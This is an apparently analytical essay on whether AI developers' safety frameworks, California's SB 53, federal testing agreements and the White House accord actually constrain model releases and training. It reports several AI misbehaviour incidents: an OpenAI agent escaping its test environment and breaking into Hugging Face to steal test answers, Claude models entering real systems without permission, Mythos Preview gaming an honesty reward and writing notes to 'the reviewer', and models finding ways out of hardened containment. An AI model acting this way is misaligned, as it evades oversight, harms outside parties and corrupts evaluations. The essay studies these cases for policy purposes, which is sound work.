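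The size of the penalty also matters. In the earlier model, a company complies only if complying costs no more than openly breaking the rule or amending it. Suppose amending is impractical, complying would cost $1,000 million, and breaking the rule would cost $800 million in lost trust and staff. One maximum fine in California would raise the cost of breaking the rule to $801 million, so the company would still break it. The largest EU fine for a company with $10 billion in revenue would be $300 million, which would raise the cost to $1,100 million, so the company would comply.

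That assumes the Commission would certainly find out and impose the maximum fine. If the company thought the chance of this was one in two, the expected total would be $950 million and the company would still break the rule. The Commission would also have to prove a breach of the AI Act, because departing from the voluntary code is not an offence in itself.

### The first complaints

The first public test of SB 53 came five weeks after the law took effect. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that Altman said was the first to reach "High" for cybersecurity under the Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project then accused OpenAI of breaking the law. Nolan (2026) reported both sides in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*.

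1. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards against misaligned behaviour, such as deception or sabotage, for a model that is High in cybersecurity.
2. OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity.
3. OpenAI released it apparently without those safeguards.
4. SB 53 requires OpenAI to follow its framework.

OpenAI rejects the first step. It reads the framework as requiring these safeguards only when high hacking ability comes "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone for long periods. It judged that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability, based on indirect tests and the opinion of internal experts. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified it in the safety report published with the model. It was "confident" that it had complied with SB 53.

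The Midas Project replied that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already outscored all other models on tests of autonomous work, so OpenAI could not prove that the new model lacked this ability. It added that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, read the relevant documents and did not find them ambiguous.

OpenAI may have meant the rule this way from the start, because misaligned behaviour matters more in a model that works for days without supervision. But OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive test of long-range autonomy. Under a precautionary rule, that uncertainty would have been a reason to add the safeguards. Instead, it was unclear both what the rule meant and whether the model met its condition, and OpenAI resolved both questions in favour of release. Even if it was right about both, it published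 its reading of the rule only when it released the model that the rule affected.

The vague wording helps OpenAI legally in two ways. A court might accept OpenAI's reading of the framework and find no violation. If the court rejected that reading, OpenAI could still argue that its statements about compliance were reasonable and made in good faith. That defense would protect it from a penalty for misleading the public, but not from one for failing to follow the framework. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called the possible violation "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 requires so little. OpenAI could have amended the clause before the launch and published its reasons within 30 days.

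The attorney general's office told Nolan in February that it was committed to enforcing the law, but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

The Midas Project's complaint about Grok 4.5 should be easier to decide. The law required a transparency report by the day of release, and SpaceXAI dated its model card six days later. Unless the company had published the required information elsewhere, it was late, however its framework is interpreted. SB 53 may therefore work better where it sets a requirement itself, such as a deadline, than where it relies on the company's wording.

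A more serious event in July 2026 showed a gap in the law. OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of an agent that ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model when the agent escaped its test environment and broke into Hugging Face to steal the test answers. In a letter to Altman on 3 August, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 counterparts from other states said that OpenAI realised its agent was responsible only after Hugging Face had detected the intrusion and told the FBI.

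The 15 officials told OpenAI to preserve its records and not to punish whistleblowers. They also asked it to stop internal tests that push models to attempt advanced attacks until it could run the tests safely. They relied on their states' consumer-protection and privacy laws and on federal law. California was not among the signatories.

SB 53 may not have required OpenAI to report the break-in as a "critical safety incident". Three of the four kinds of incident the law lists involve death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about, which the break-in apparently did not cause. The fourth occurs when a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke such behaviour and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Exploiting a software flaw to escape might count, but a lawyer could argue that it involved no deception.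 The attorneys general made a simpler argument, that OpenAI had failed to control a dangerous product.

### Federal testing behind closed doors

The US government has relied on agreements rather than legislation. In 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let a Commerce Department institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), test their models before release. Google, Microsoft and xAI made similar agreements in May 2026 (Washington Examiner, *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government*, 2026). CAISI looks at risks to national security, including hacking and misuse. These agreements give officials information and some influence, but no legal power to stop a release.

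An executive order of 2 June 2026 directed officials to develop a broader testing framework. They presented it to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies at the White House on 4 August, and the companies agreed to it. The administration decided not to publish the framework. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reconstructs its contents from accounts by people familiar with the process and from other press reports.

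A developer can voluntarily hand a model to the government for up to 30 days before release. The framework reportedly covers closed models (those whose weights the developer keeps private) that are state of the art and pose a national security risk, but one of Nolan's sources said it doesn't clearly define either condition. Under the June order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, and the tests behind that decision may be classified. A mix of officials reviews the models, and no single agency is in charge.

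Officials reportedly want models that are as close to launch as possible, so they will see what customers will get, but they may miss problems that arose earlier in development. A thirty-day review is also too short for an eight-week laboratory trial like the one by Hong and colleagues. During the review, the company's own employees would reportedly have only limited access to the model. Few companies' frameworks restrict internal use in this way, although the limit would come late in a model's development.

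Secrecy weakens the arrangement. A voluntary promise constrains a company mostly because people notice when the company breaks it. If nobody outside knows which models qualify or what the company agreed to do, it can skip a review without losing much trust, except among officials. Officials may have good reasons to keep some tests secret, because publishing them could show attackers which abilities the government fears most, or help developers train models to pass. Those reasons don't apply to how a covered model is defined, how long the review lasts or who conducts it.

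On 9 September, advocacy groups asked President Trump in a letter to publish the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), a nonprofit that works on AI policy, released the letter. The nonprofit had argued in August that a rulebook doesn't work if only the companies know what it contains.

### The White House accord

Three weeks after that letter, on 29 September 2026, Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They published this one, a single page of text and a page of signatures. It asks companies that train and release frontier models to set up four layers of control, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes:

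- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keep it from hacking other systems
- an internal team that checks whether these controls work and makes sure that the company fixes problems
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who also assesses whether they work
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of the others

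Anthropic's policy requires a yearly outside check of whether the company followed its procedures. The third layer goes further, because an auditor under the accord should judge whether the controls achieve their purpose. The fourth layer resembles the committee that already oversees safety at OpenAI. Both layers could be a real change for companies like xAI, whose published framework leaves the final decision to an internal "overall judgment".

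But the accord creates no legal requirements. Trump told reporters that it was "morally binding" and that AI companies should police themselves. None of the accord's four layers makes a release depend on the auditor's findings, so a company could receive a bad report, pass it to the board committee and launch the model anyway. The companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, which may specify what an audit has to include.

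Opinions differ on how much the accord achieves. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. The text mentions that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense. A company that advertised its compliance without appointing an auditor might face a consumer-protection claim similar to the one the attorneys general threatened over Hugging Face.

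### Proposals for a power to block releases

Under SB 53, California's attorney general can sue a company for breaking its framework but can't order it to hold back a model merely because the model is dangerous. In 2024, the state's legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Newsom vetoed it, partly because it covered models based on their size and cost rather than how risky their use was. In the EU, by contrast, Article 93 of the AI Act lets the Commission ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and the Commission can fine a developer that refuses.

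In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay from earlier in 2026, Amodei says he wants the US government to be able to block or reverse the release of an AI model if tests show an unacceptable risk. He compares AI models to aeroplanes, which must pass safety tests before they carry passengers. A qualified third party would test every model above a certain amount of computing power for four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the others worse. The testers could be a public agency or private organisations that the government licenses and inspects.

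In November Amodei set out an early outline of a federal law with five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, "speed limits" to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and measures to pace the development of the most advanced models. Anthropic has voluntarily taken first steps towards these. Amodei still opposes stopping AI development altogether, because he thinks that powerful AI can be built safely and that authoritarian states would build it first if development stopped.

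One objection is that officials don't know enough to write good rules, and Amodei used to agree. He writes that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the risks would take or how to test for them, so a detailed law might have created useless paperwork and missed the real dangers. Anthropic therefore supported transparency laws, including SB 53, the RAISE Act and a similar bill in Illinois. Amodei now believes that Claude Mythos Preview's hacking ability has made the danger clear enough for stricter rules.

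That argument is more convincing for hacking than for the other three dangers. Anthropic has found it hard to establish whether its models cross its thresholds for biological weapons and automated research, and a government agency would have much the same tests. The law would therefore have to specify what happens when the evidence is unclear. Many models of uncertain safety will go on sale if the government must show that a model is too dangerous. Requiring developers to show that their models are safe enough, as aircraft manufacturers have to, would avoid this, but the agency could then delay a harmless model for months. In his essay, Amodei wants to block models that do not meet high safety standards, which puts the burden on the developer, but he also describes the power as applying when an assessment finds unacceptable risk, which puts it on the government.

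Others worry about how a government would use the power. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, already sees the unpublished White House framework as a "de facto licensing regime" that could be more arbitrary than the Biden administration's approach, even though companies take part voluntarily. A president who could block a release might favour a friendly company or punish a critic. Amodei would limit the power to the four dangers and add protections against favouritism. Such protections would be hard to enforce if the tests stayed classified, because a company whose release was blocked could not compare its results with a rival's.

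Representative Lori Trahan wants government oversight done by a civilian agency that the public can question. She is a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that would create a civilian-led federal system.

Smaller companies fear that official approval will favour the largest ones, whether or not the rules apply to everyone. The White House framework reportedly exempts models with open weights from review, but some of their developers expect customers to choose "government-approved" closed models instead. This exemption would also leave a gap in any power to block releases. An agency can order a company to switch off a model that runs on the company's own computers, but it cannot recall published weights, because people can keep copies. The agency would have to block an open model before release, and it would have no such authority over Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba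 that publish their weights abroad.

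## Evidence from release decisions

Even with these laws and agreements, the company makes the first decision about releasing a model. Its framework constrained that decision if the framework required something specific that the company did and probably would not have done otherwise.

Most releases provide little evidence about whether frameworks constrain companies. When a model is far below every threshold, its developer has little to do except run the tests. The informative cases are releases where a model was at or near a threshold, where critics accused the company of breaking a promise, or where the company gave something up. These are also the cases that people wrote about, so they are not a random sample, and their success rate is not a reliable estimate of how often frameworks work.

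The public record also over-represents cases that make the companies look good. Companies write their own system cards, and they announce when they hold a model back because it is good publicity. They have no reason to announce that managers considered a safeguard and dropped it, or that they interpreted an unfavourable test result generously the week before a launch. Watchdogs publicise unflattering cases, but mostly those that outsiders can see, such as a missing document. Anthropic also publishes more than most of its rivals, so its decisions, good and bad, are easier to find.

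### OpenAI on biology and hacking

Under OpenAI's April 2025 framework, the company can release a model that reaches the "High" level only with safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm. On 17 July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and carry out tasks on a virtual computer, and treated it as High in biology and chemistry. No earlier OpenAI model had received that label. OpenAI wrote in the system card that it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but was taking a precautionary approach.

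OpenAI trained the model to refuse dangerous requests and monitored its conversations in two stages. A quick classifier picked out conversations about biology, and a slower reasoning model then judged whether the content was dangerous.

The framework had a reasonably clear trigger, and OpenAI acted on it, though the framework didn't specify the safeguards. It is harder to tell whether OpenAI would have done the same without a framework. It had already put a biology monitor on o3 and o4-mini, two models it released in April 2025 and judged to be below High. Anthropic had also activated its ASL-3 safeguards eight weeks before ChatGPT agent came out, so a launch with much weaker protection would have looked bad. OpenAI would therefore probably have used some kind of monitor anyway. But it may have built the April monitor because it expected later models to reach the threshold. In June it warned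 publicly that it expected its next models to reach High in biology.

OpenAI's decision to label the model High is better evidence that the framework constrained it. OpenAI could have left the model below High by saying that nobody had proved it dangerous, but it chose the interpretation that required more work.

OpenAI was similarly cautious about hacking when it released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. It said it lacked definitive evidence that the model could automate an attack from start to finish, but it added safeguards. It sent suspicious requests to a less capable model, GPT-5.2, and offered vetted security professionals wider access. It also held back full access from developers who pay to build on its models.

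The Midas Project's complaint concerned the safeguards against misaligned behaviour, where OpenAI was also uncertain but left the extra protection out. The framework left room for both choices in the same launch, so it is hard to credit it with the first without also blaming it for the second.

In August 2026 OpenAI applied its "Critical" level to Astra as a precaution, but the measures it announced at the time mostly concerned work inside the company.

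### Google's late model card and its early warnings

Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later. Google described the first release as experimental. In August, 60 British lawmakers signed a letter accusing Google of breaking the promises it had made at Seoul, which Google denied.

Google's framework did not require a public report by the time Gemini 2.5 Pro was released, and Google could do all the required testing, planning and approving in private. For three weeks, people using the model had no way to know whether it had reached any of the framework's thresholds. Google later reported that it had reached the alert threshold for hacking but not the dangerous level.

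Google handled the next warning better. On 1 August 2025 it released Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version that reasons for longer, to subscribers on its most expensive plan. In the model card, it disclosed that the model had reached the early-warning level for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Google said it was evaluating the model further and had taken precautions.

Google probably had an early-warning level to report because of its framework. The framework explains much less about the precautions Google took, since it didn't prescribe any.

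### Amazon's Nova Premier

Amazon's case is less dramatic and probably more typical. Its framework covers weapons of mass destruction, hacking, and automated AI research, and requires an evaluation before release. Amazon released Nova Premier, then its most capable model, on 30 April 2025. In July its researchers published an evaluation that combined automated tests, attacks by experts, and studies of how much the model helped people. They concluded that Nova Premier was below the thresholds and safe to release.

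The commitment was specific enough to check, and by Amazon's account the company kept it. Amazon would presumably have run some safety tests anyway, but it is not obvious that a company selling mostly to businesses would have studied whether its model could help with biological weapons if it had not promised to. So the framework may well have caused some testing. It did not put the release at risk, because the model was not near the frontier, and the evidence became public more than two months after the model was released.

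### What Anthropic found in Claude Mythos Preview

Claude Mythos Preview is the best-known case of a company holding back a finished model. In April 2026, organisations got access only through Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and fixing flaws in important software, and its terms restricted them to cybersecurity work.

The model's hacking ability had alarmed Anthropic. The company's *System Card* (2026) reports that, with little human help, the model found previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and, in many cases, turned them into working attacks. It also solved every challenge Anthropic ran from Cybench, the set of hacking problems xAI used for its early thresholds, so Cybench could no longer measure improvement.

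A more realistic test used the Firefox browser. Anthropic gave models 50 kinds of crash in an old version, with some of the browser's defences removed, and asked them to build an attack that could run any code. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had managed this twice in several hundred attempts. In figures Anthropic published later, Mythos Preview succeeded in 70.8 percent of trials. Nearly all of its successes relied on the same two flaws, which Firefox had since fixed. When Anthropic removed those flaws from the test, Mythos Preview still beat the older models.

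An outside tester found that an early version of the model could complete a simulated attack on a corporate network that would take an expert more than ten hours. No other model had done so. The simulation had no active defenders, and the model failed to break out of a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox (a sealed environment for running untrusted programs). The tester concluded that the model could attack at least small companies with weak security.

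### What the policy required for Mythos Preview

In a footnote to the system card, Anthropic stated that the decision to withhold the model "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". This is because the policy in force had no threshold for hacking. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), which had taken effect five days earlier, lists four thresholds: known chemical and biological weapons, new chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by the model, and automated research.

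Cyber operations had once been on the RSP's list of capabilities to watch. In the October 2024 version, as *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* noted at the time, Anthropic wrote that cyber operations "require significant investigation" but set no threshold. It also wrote that it would consider tiered access or phased releases for models with advanced hacking skills, which is close to what it did with Mythos Preview. The February 2026 rewrite removed the entry. Staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February, the day the rewrite took effect, which may be a coincidence.

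Anthropic assessed the remaining thresholds and judged the overall risk to be low. It couldn't be confident whether the model had crossed the threshold for known weapons, so it applied protections at least as strong as ASL-3. It thought the risk from new weapons would stay low even after a general release.

Anthropic had the most trouble with the threshold for automated research, which was AI doubling the pace of progress. Its capability measurements had started rising between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on where it placed the bend in the trend. Anthropic said the gains it could identify came from human researchers, whom it had interviewed, but it couldn't publish the details.

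Anthropic also surveyed technical staff, who thought the model made them about four times as productive on average. It estimated that this less than doubled progress. If progress grows as productivity raised to some power *e*, that estimate holds only if *e* is below 0.5, since 4^0.5 = 2. Anthropic added that doubling progress would take productivity gains roughly ten times larger, which implies an *e* of about 0.19, since 40^0.19 is about 2. That is a strong assumption to base a decision on, and Anthropic said it was less confident in its conclusion than it had been for any earlier model.

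None of this would have blocked the launch, because Anthropic would not have had to stop even if the model had crossed the research threshold. It could have sold Mythos Preview to the general public with its biology filters and a published discussion of risk, and still complied with its framework.

### Whether the framework failed or judgment worked

One reading is that the framework missed the risk that mattered. Anthropic thought the model was too dangerous to release because of its hacking ability, which the company's rules didn't cover. The danger was already well known. OpenAI's and Google's frameworks had hacking thresholds, and Anthropic had removed its own mention of the subject six weeks before the announcement. Because the decision was discretionary, outsiders also had nothing to hold the company to. Anthropic could have released the model in April because a rival was about to release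 one, and it would not have broken any promise.

The other reading is that judgment handled a situation that rules could not. Anthropic writes in the policy that catastrophic risks "are not the only risks we consider important", and the April revision made explicit that the company might pause or hold back a model even when no commitment applied. Its executives acted within weeks of seeing an unexpected jump in ability. A threshold written in 2024 might have relied on a test like Cybench, which weaker models were close to passing, or might have required an outright halt that would have kept the model from the people repairing software. Offering the model to defenders first was arguably better than anything a rule would have produced.

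I think both readings describe the April decision correctly, and that they disagree mostly about the next one.

Anthropic's managers were willing to be careful in April 2026, but the company's safety framework did not require them to withhold the model and would not have stopped less careful managers from releasing it. The case therefore fails the first condition of the test for constraint.

The policy may still have helped indirectly. Anthropic monitored its partners for misuse with small classifiers similar to those it had built for its ASL-3 work under an earlier version of the policy. Anthropic also had ordinary reasons to limit the release. It had no filters ready that could block hacking without blocking customers, a serious attack traced to its model would have been very damaging, and the limited launch brought it a lot of attention.

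### Claude Fable 5 and the safeguards Anthropic chose

The restriction lasted nine weeks. In April, Anthropic had said it hoped to offer models of this class to everyone once it had safeguards that reliably prevented misuse. This resembled an if-then commitment, but Anthropic made it after the model existed, when it knew which ability worried it and roughly which filters it needed.

On 9 June, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for the public and Claude Mythos 5 for those who already had access to Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Both use the same underlying model. When Fable 5's classifiers detect a request about a restricted subject, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user gets a notice. Anthropic reported that Opus 4.8 stepped in during fewer than 5 percent of sessions.

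Its policy required only some of these safeguards.

| Safeguard on Fable 5 | Had the model crossed a threshold? | Required by the policy? |
|---|---|---|
| Filters for known chemical and biological weapons | Uncertain, so Anthropic treated it as crossed | Yes |
| Much broader filters on biology and chemistry | Anthropic judged that it had not | No |
| Filters for hacking | The policy had no threshold | No |
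| Filters for work on frontier AI models | Anthropic judged that it had not | No |
| Filters against copying the model's abilities to train a rival | The policy had no threshold | No |

Hacking does appear in Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, a separate document it wrote for legal purposes. A model in the framework's first tier gives meaningful help with known attack methods but still depends on people for large operations. A model in the second tier can run whole operations alone and invent new methods. Anthropic put Mythos 5 in the first tier and wrote that it had "chosen to deploy additional mitigations" because of the model's strong results. By Anthropic's account, then, neither document required the hacking filters.

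The broader biology filters are harder to judge. Anthropic's rewritten threshold for new weapons had taken effect two weeks before the launch, and a model crosses it only if it can replace scarce specialists. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 did not cross it, but said this judgment was much less clear than before. It thought the model could materially increase an expert team's chances of success, which might have counted as significant help under the old wording.

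In one exercise, biologists worked with AI specialists and Mythos 5 on a harmless research problem. Two of the three teams of generalists beat all three teams of specialists. The teams had 16 hours, and graders estimated that the work would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI. Mowshowitz writes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that the model has probably crossed the threshold in the sense that motivated the policy, whatever the exact wording.

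Anthropic had announced in April that it would probably revise the wording, because on a literal reading many existing models already gave significant help, so the change is less suspicious than its timing makes it look. The change also made little difference to the restrictions users faced at launch. Under the April policy, crossing the threshold would have committed Anthropic to protections as strong as ASL-3 over a wider range of biology, and Fable 5 launched with filters on most of biology and chemistry anyway. However, Anthropic can now narrow those filters without breaking a promise, and it has said it wants to do so as soon as possible.

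Anthropic also judged for itself whether the safeguards were good enough to release the model. A reward programme produced no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours of attempts. The UK's AI Security Institute found a way to get single questions past the hacking filters within hours. After about two more days, it could sometimes get the model through several steps of an attack, but not reliably through a whole one. The institute was still testing when Anthropic released Fable 5. The phrase "reliably prevent misuse" was loose enough to allow the release despite the institute's result.

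### What other people's pressure achieved

Two outside reactions changed the release more quickly than the policy did. The first was to the filters on AI development. Anthropic had planned to make Fable 5 less effective at this work, in about 0.03 percent of traffic, without telling the user. According to Mowshowitz, customers were furious, and within 48 hours Anthropic apologised and promised to make the intervention visible.

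The second came from the United States government, which imposed export controls on both models on 12 June, three days after the launch (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Amazon researchers had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws and, in one case, write code demonstrating an attack. The order barred foreign nationals from accessing the models. Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

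The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier that blocked the reported method in over 99 percent of cases. Anthropic maintained that the method had exposed nothing dangerous, because every model it tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration. If that is right, the government stopped a release over a minor weakness. The episode still showed that officials could take a model off the market within days, using a power unrelated to the company's framework or to any frontier AI law.

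By contrast, a worse assessment under Anthropic's own policy has no automatic effect on a release. After incidents during hacking tests, Anthropic raised its estimate of the catastrophic risk posed by misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low" in the system card for its later models Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. The policy's plan for that risk is to describe it in Risk Reports.

### Studies of whether companies keep their promises

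Individual cases can mislead, so a comparison across companies would help. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and Bommasani, 2025) uses a detailed scoring scheme to rate 16 companies' public disclosures against the eight promises that companies made to the Biden administration in 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and the average was a little over half. On protecting model weights, the average was 17 percent, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

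A zero means the researchers found no public evidence, so a company with excellent but secret security would score badly. The study also covers the White House promises, not the frameworks, many of which are newer and more detailed. Still, it suggests that signing a promise is a poor guide to whether a company will show that it kept the promise.

Some of the most specific evidence about frameworks comes from a company's review of itself. In its October 2024 review, Anthropic listed four lapses, including a late round of tests and a change to a prescribed test of autonomy, and judged that all four posed minimal risk. It responded to the late tests partly by allowing itself six months between rounds instead of three, arguing that rushed tests were worse. That may be true, but the change also means that the same delay would no longer count as a lapse.

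The table sets the releases against the three conditions. The last column is the least certain.

| Release | Did the framework require something specific? | Did the company do it? | Would it probably have done so anyway? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | Tests, but no public report by the release date | Google reported tests, after the release | Probably |
| Nova Premier, April 2025 | Tests for three dangers | Yes, by Amazon's account | Some tests, perhaps not all |
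| Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, May 2025 | Partly: strong resistance to jailbreaks and theft | Mostly | A weaker filter, probably later |
| Grok 4, July 2025 | No, xAI's draft did not cover it | Nothing to comply with | Does not apply |
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | Safeguards before release, but not which ones | Yes | Some of them |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, August 2025 | An assessment and a response plan | Apparently | Unclear |
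| GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | Yes, though the wording is in dispute | Hacking safeguards yes, misalignment safeguards disputed | Some of them |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Not to withhold it | Anthropic withheld it by choice | Yes |
| Claude Fable 5, filters for known weapons, June 2026 | Yes | Yes | Probably, since the filters already existed |
| Claude Fable 5, other new filters, June 2026 | No | Anthropic added them by choice | Yes |

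## Evidence from decisions about training and internal use

Release is a late point to start controlling a model. By then, thieves may have copied its weights, it may have misbehaved in its developer's own tests, as OpenAI's agent did when it broke into Hugging Face, and staff may have used it to speed up work on its successors. METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR thought help from AI explained much of the change, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

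Tests just before release can also miss the problem. On 30 July 2026 Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models got into real computer systems without permission, because an outside tester's environment was connected to the internet by mistake. Anthropic later wrote that its audits before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present".

### What the frameworks require during training

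OpenAI has one of the clearest conditions on development. According to its *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, models at the High level need safeguards only before deployment, but at the Critical level OpenAI must sufficiently reduce the risks "during development, irrespective of deployment plans". The rule therefore applies even if OpenAI keeps the model in-house.

The word "sufficiently" leaves the required standard unclear. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the April 2025 version, welcomes the attention to misaligned models in internal use. But it objects that the sections on safeguards don't specify how sure OpenAI must be that the safeguards work, and concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

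Anthropic promises to "delay AI development and deployment as needed", but only for a model past its threshold for automated research, and only while it has a clear lead over its competitors. Otherwise, the duties triggered by internal use mostly concern reporting. A Risk Report must cover any internal model that poses significantly more risk than earlier ones. This includes at least every model that Anthropic uses for "large-scale, fully autonomous research". If Anthropic starts using such a model between reports, the next report must explain how the company made that decision and whether it still looks reasonable. The Responsible Scaling Officer approves relevant decisions about development and can refuse them, but the policy doesn't specify which findings would require a refusal.

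xAI's June 2026 framework has the broadest condition, since it covers development as well as sale and use, but xAI itself decides whether the risk is acceptable.

### OpenAI's training pause

OpenAI has come closest to saying that its framework delayed a training run. On 18 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it had slowed down because of both the Hugging Face incident and Astra's possible Critical rating for hacking.

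The slowdown mainly affected reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error to earn rewards. OpenAI paused this training for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, while it strengthened its research systems and tested them by attacking them. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold and did smaller runs first to see how the model behaved. OpenAI wrote that the security work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

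The Hugging Face incident could by itself explain much of this. Any company whose agent had just broken into another firm would have good reason to stop and fix its test environments, with or without a framework. However, OpenAI insisted that the new measures were not simply a reaction to the incident, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

The rules that applied specifically to Astra are better evidence. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) notes that Astra was not involved in the break-in. OpenAI required its new monitoring for other models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol when they used tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. After deciding on 7 August that Astra might be Critical, it extended the monitoring to every use of Astra with tools. If the monitors flag a likely breach of a critical security boundary,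 staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, or they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI also required its strictest security for Astra and for other work related to hacking, and gave the possible Critical rating as the reason.

The framework probably constrained some of OpenAI's work on Astra. It required safeguards during development, OpenAI added them, and part of the extra protection was linked more closely to the threshold than to the incident. But the framework did not specify which safeguards to use or how long any pause should last, and OpenAI might have treated a model unusually good at hacking the same way without it.

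Sam Altman's explanation was also broader than the framework. He wrote that OpenAI had always said it would act "if we felt that model capabilities were outstripping" safety and alignment. Managers could make that judgment at any level of capability. OpenAI announced on the same day that it was rewriting the framework, most of which dated from 2023. Andrew Freedman of the nonprofit Fathom told Axios that OpenAI was making a legitimate effort, and that more of its researchers would have left if it had not paused. The risk of losing them gave the company another motive for pausing.

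By 23 October, OpenAI had published *Securing our frontier model training environment*, which described how it would resume frontier training. OpenAI had used its strongest models to attack the new containment. The models found new routes to the internet and ways to escape hardened virtual machines (simulated computers meant to isolate whatever runs inside them).

### Anthropic's earlier pauses

On 14 August, four days before OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic said that its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. Some of its training was probably paused at the time. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, Anthropic disclosed that it had for several weeks stopped training unreleased models in its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments. An environment is a set of tasks with a way of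 scoring the model's attempts. Most of this training had resumed by the end of August, with a new classifier to detect escape attempts.

Anthropic also described two earlier interruptions.

- In February, it threw away three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview. The model had begun writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and was gaming a reward for honesty by piling on caveats. Anthropic went back to a saved copy from before this behaviour and changed the environments.
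- In April, it froze changes to its training environments for about a month. It found problems in more than 10 percent of them, including tasks that a model could pass by cheating and tasks that were broken. It also found that some runs had accidentally trained on the model's written reasoning, which might teach a model to hide what it is thinking.

Anthropic attributed these decisions to the incidents and to defects in its training, not to a capability threshold. They were also partly ordinary quality control, because a model that has learned to cheat on its tasks is a worse product. The company gave up more when it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work starting in April, and its product teams stopped developing most new features.

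In *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, Nolan (2026) compared the summer's pauses at the two companies. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, called them "a good first step" but wanted slowdowns that outsiders could predict and verify, "not just ad hoc decisions".

By then, more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build a way to slow frontier development if necessary. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter within hours. In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing that companies should improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up.

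### Anthropic's measures of November 2026

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually longest stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous body of text and other data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the central passage of the announcement. The main purpose of the delay was to gain time to protect the weights better and improve the model's alignment. Amodei wrote that no incident, or credible concern about one, prompted the decision.

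This decision, which some headlines wrongly described as a pause in releasing the next model, was separate from Anthropic's decision to pause releases of models it had already trained.

| Measure | What it covers | When it ends | Did the policy in force require it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining delay | The next generation of models | January at the earliest, later if Anthropic isn't satisfied | No |
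| Release pause | General release of new frontier models | When the filters against misuse improve | Perhaps in part |
| Limited internal use | Full use of one frontier model by staff | After more testing and stronger monitoring | No, only reporting |
| 14-day wait | Using a model that "advances the frontier" for research on making later models more capable | No date; Anthropic calls it an experiment | No |
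| Staff moves | Dozens of technical staff, then more than 100 others | Indefinite for the first group | No |

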